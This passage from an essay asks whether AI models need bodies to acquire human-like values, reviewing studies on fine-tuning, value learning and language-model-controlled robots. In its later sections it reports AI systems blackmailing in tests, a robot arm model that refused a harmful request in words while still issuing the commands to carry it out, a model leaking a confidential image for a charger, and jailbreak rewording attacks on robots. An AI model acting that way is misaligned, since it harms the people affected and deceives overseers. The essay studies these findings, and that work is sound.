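A model can also learn to produce human-like sensory ratings without acquiring any senses. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. On new words, the correlation between its ratings and people's rose above 0.8 for seven of 11 sensory and motor features. Before training, its ratings for sight had been slightly worse than guesses. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of sensory features also improved on English words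 and on motor features, so the models had done more than memorize answers. But training in a question-and-answer format barely improved the ratings. A model may therefore match people on one kind of test without its concepts becoming more human-like in general.

### Whether human-like concepts help a machine learn values

An older experiment connects concepts to values more directly. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used a set of 50 actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or giving a customer the table she had reserved. One group of people rated how ethical each action was, and another rated how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then repeatedly chose from ten of the actions and received a reward based on the ethical ratings.

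The program used a table of similarities between actions to generalise. If stealing a coin from a shopkeeper earned a low reward, it predicted a low reward for any action the table listed as similar. It learned faster and chose fewer unethical actions with human similarity ratings than with ratings from any of the language models. Its rewards fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the human ratings with random ones.

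The relationship was much weaker among the language models' own similarity ratings. The correlation between how human-like the ratings were and how much reward the program earned was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Ratings from GPT-3.5 worked well even though they weren't very human-like. The actions also came from only one area of morality (justice), and the people who rated them were English-speaking internet users from the United States.

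Human-like concepts made it easier to learn human values here, but the reward determined which values the program learned. If the researchers had reversed the rewards, so that stealing the coin earned a high reward, the same table would have helped the program learn that it should cheat the taxi driver too.

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, trained small networks on a game in which a frog and a toad can help each other. Some of the networks came to respond similarly to their own distress and to the other animal's, somewhat as mirror neurons do for actions. This happened when the network was neither too large nor too small and the game linked the two animals' fortunes. The networks had no bodies, so bodily experience isn't necessary for this kind of overlap. But they learned from examples of the right moves, and "distress" was just a loss of energy in the game, so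 the experiment doesn't show that the overlap would make a network help without being taught to.

### Describing hunger without needing food

Kadambi and colleagues reply that language models only describe human concerns and "parse 'hunger' without ever knowing need". One of their examples is a picture of a few dots placed like the joints of a moving person. People see a person immediately, but one model labeled it a constellation. Newer models do better, though turning the picture slightly can still cause errors. This is evidence about perception, however, and someone who couldn't recognize the person in the dots might still be kind.

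Their argument about safety is more relevant to values. Marco Iacoboni, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *AI Body Gap* that without internal costs an AI has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently". Mazeika found that large models had consistent preferences without such costs, which is evidence against the part about consistency. But Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often changed their answers when asked repeatedly which emoji suited a message, so consistency in one kind of choice doesn't guarantee it in another.

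*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the reply. Zare accepts that language models have internal representations of emotions and that these affect the models' behavior. In one experiment Zare cites, strengthening or weakening such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed how often it resorted to blackmail in tests. Zare calls this functional emotion, which doesn't require the model to feel anything.

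Zare thinks an agent needs three more things before its emotions can become part of a lasting character with its own values: internal states that affect whether it can keep operating, a history that changes how it responds, and a model of itself that connects the two. A written statement that the battery is low doesn't meet the first condition, because later text can contradict it and the program can ignore it, whereas a flat battery stops the machine regardless. Zare allows that a system made of text could meet this condition if its description of its own state actually limited what it could do next.

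But Zare doesn't claim that such stakes would make a machine good, and warns that "a self-preserving system can be dangerous". The stakes are supposed to explain why a value belongs to the agent, not what the value is. So even if Zare is right, giving a language model a battery it has to keep charged might make its values more its own without making them more human-like.

Some values probably do not require a bodily stake in the outcome. People leave money to charities in their wills, although nothing that happens after they die can help or harm their bodies. An advocate of embodiment can answer that these people learned to care about others while they had bodies. That may be true, but it describes how people acquired the value, and a machine might acquire it in another way.

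Under Zare's own test, a value should keep influencing an agent's plans when superficial details change and when nobody is there to approve, and it should fit with the agent's other commitments. The test doesn't mention bodies, so researchers can apply it to a chatbot. The results so far are mixed. Zare cites a 2024 study by Grgur Kovač and colleagues in which the values that language models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. A model that stops being honest after fifty messages didn't value honesty much, but better training might solve that problem without giving the model a body.

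### Bodies at second hand

Language models are still an imperfect comparison, because people with bodies wrote most of their training text. A model can produce text calling it disgusting to mistreat a corpse without ever having been at risk of infection, but the writers it learned from inherited their disgust from ancestors who were at risk. The people whose judgments guide later training also have bodies. Zare similarly notes that human text already contains the relationships among fear, anger and shame, so a model could learn them without having emotions itself.

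Text seems to preserve much of the structure of human values. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that a program can recover the main human values from the wording of questionnaire items about as well as researchers can from people's answers. *Language writ large* suggests that constraints built into human language may partly explain why chatbots' writing seems deep even though chatbots have no senses to connect words to things.

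The claim that a body is necessary could mean that each agent needs its own body, or that human-like values must originate with embodied creatures. Language models are evidence against the first claim, at least for the values they act on as well as talk about. They can't be used to test the second, because that would require training them on writing by intelligent authors who never had bodies, and no such writing exists.

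If language models can get the benefit of bodily experience from what people have written, it may not matter to an engineer that they couldn't have got it without people. But human writing also records cruelty, envy and revenge, so developers have to select among the values it contains, much as Byrnes would select among innate drives.

### Language models that control robots

Engineers now also use language models to control robots, which seems to offer a more direct way to test whether giving a model a body changes its values. So far, researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of whether such robots would do harm.

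In a 2025 study, Andrew Hundt and colleagues asked several language models how a robot should treat people with different identities and whether it should carry out various commands. Some models labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Because the models only answered written questions about robots, the results show what they might do with a body, but the study did not test how having one affects a model's values.

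Sheng Yin and colleagues tested agents in a simulated home with 750 tasks, many of them dangerous. Even the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the dangerous tasks when the instructions were detailed, and changing the language model made little difference. Alexander Robey and colleagues attacked three robot systems, including a commercial robot dog, with a program that rewords harmful requests until a model accepts them. The attacks often had a 100% success rate.

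Another team, led by Hangtao Zhang, found that a model controlling a robot arm could refuse a harmful request in words while still issuing the commands to carry it out. The model had apparently learned to refuse in conversation but not when controlling the arm. Like the corner-seeking mouse, it had learned something narrower than its designers intended, so its refusals did not yet amount to a value.

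None of these experiments compares the same model with and without a body while keeping the task and instructions the same. The models also get their bodies after most of their learning is finished, so a body can reveal what a model already values or give it new ways to act, but has little chance to shape those values. To test whether a body shapes values, researchers would have to let two copies of a model keep learning from similar experiences, one of them through a robot that could run out of power or break, and then give both the same new choices.

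The closest attempt came in 2025, when the company Andon Labs put language models in control of a robot vacuum cleaner and had them do household errands, such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot. In a side test, the researchers let the battery run low and offered the robot a charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it was so blurry that the model may not have recognised the contents as confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers didn't report making the same request when the battery was full, so the low battery may not have affected either response.
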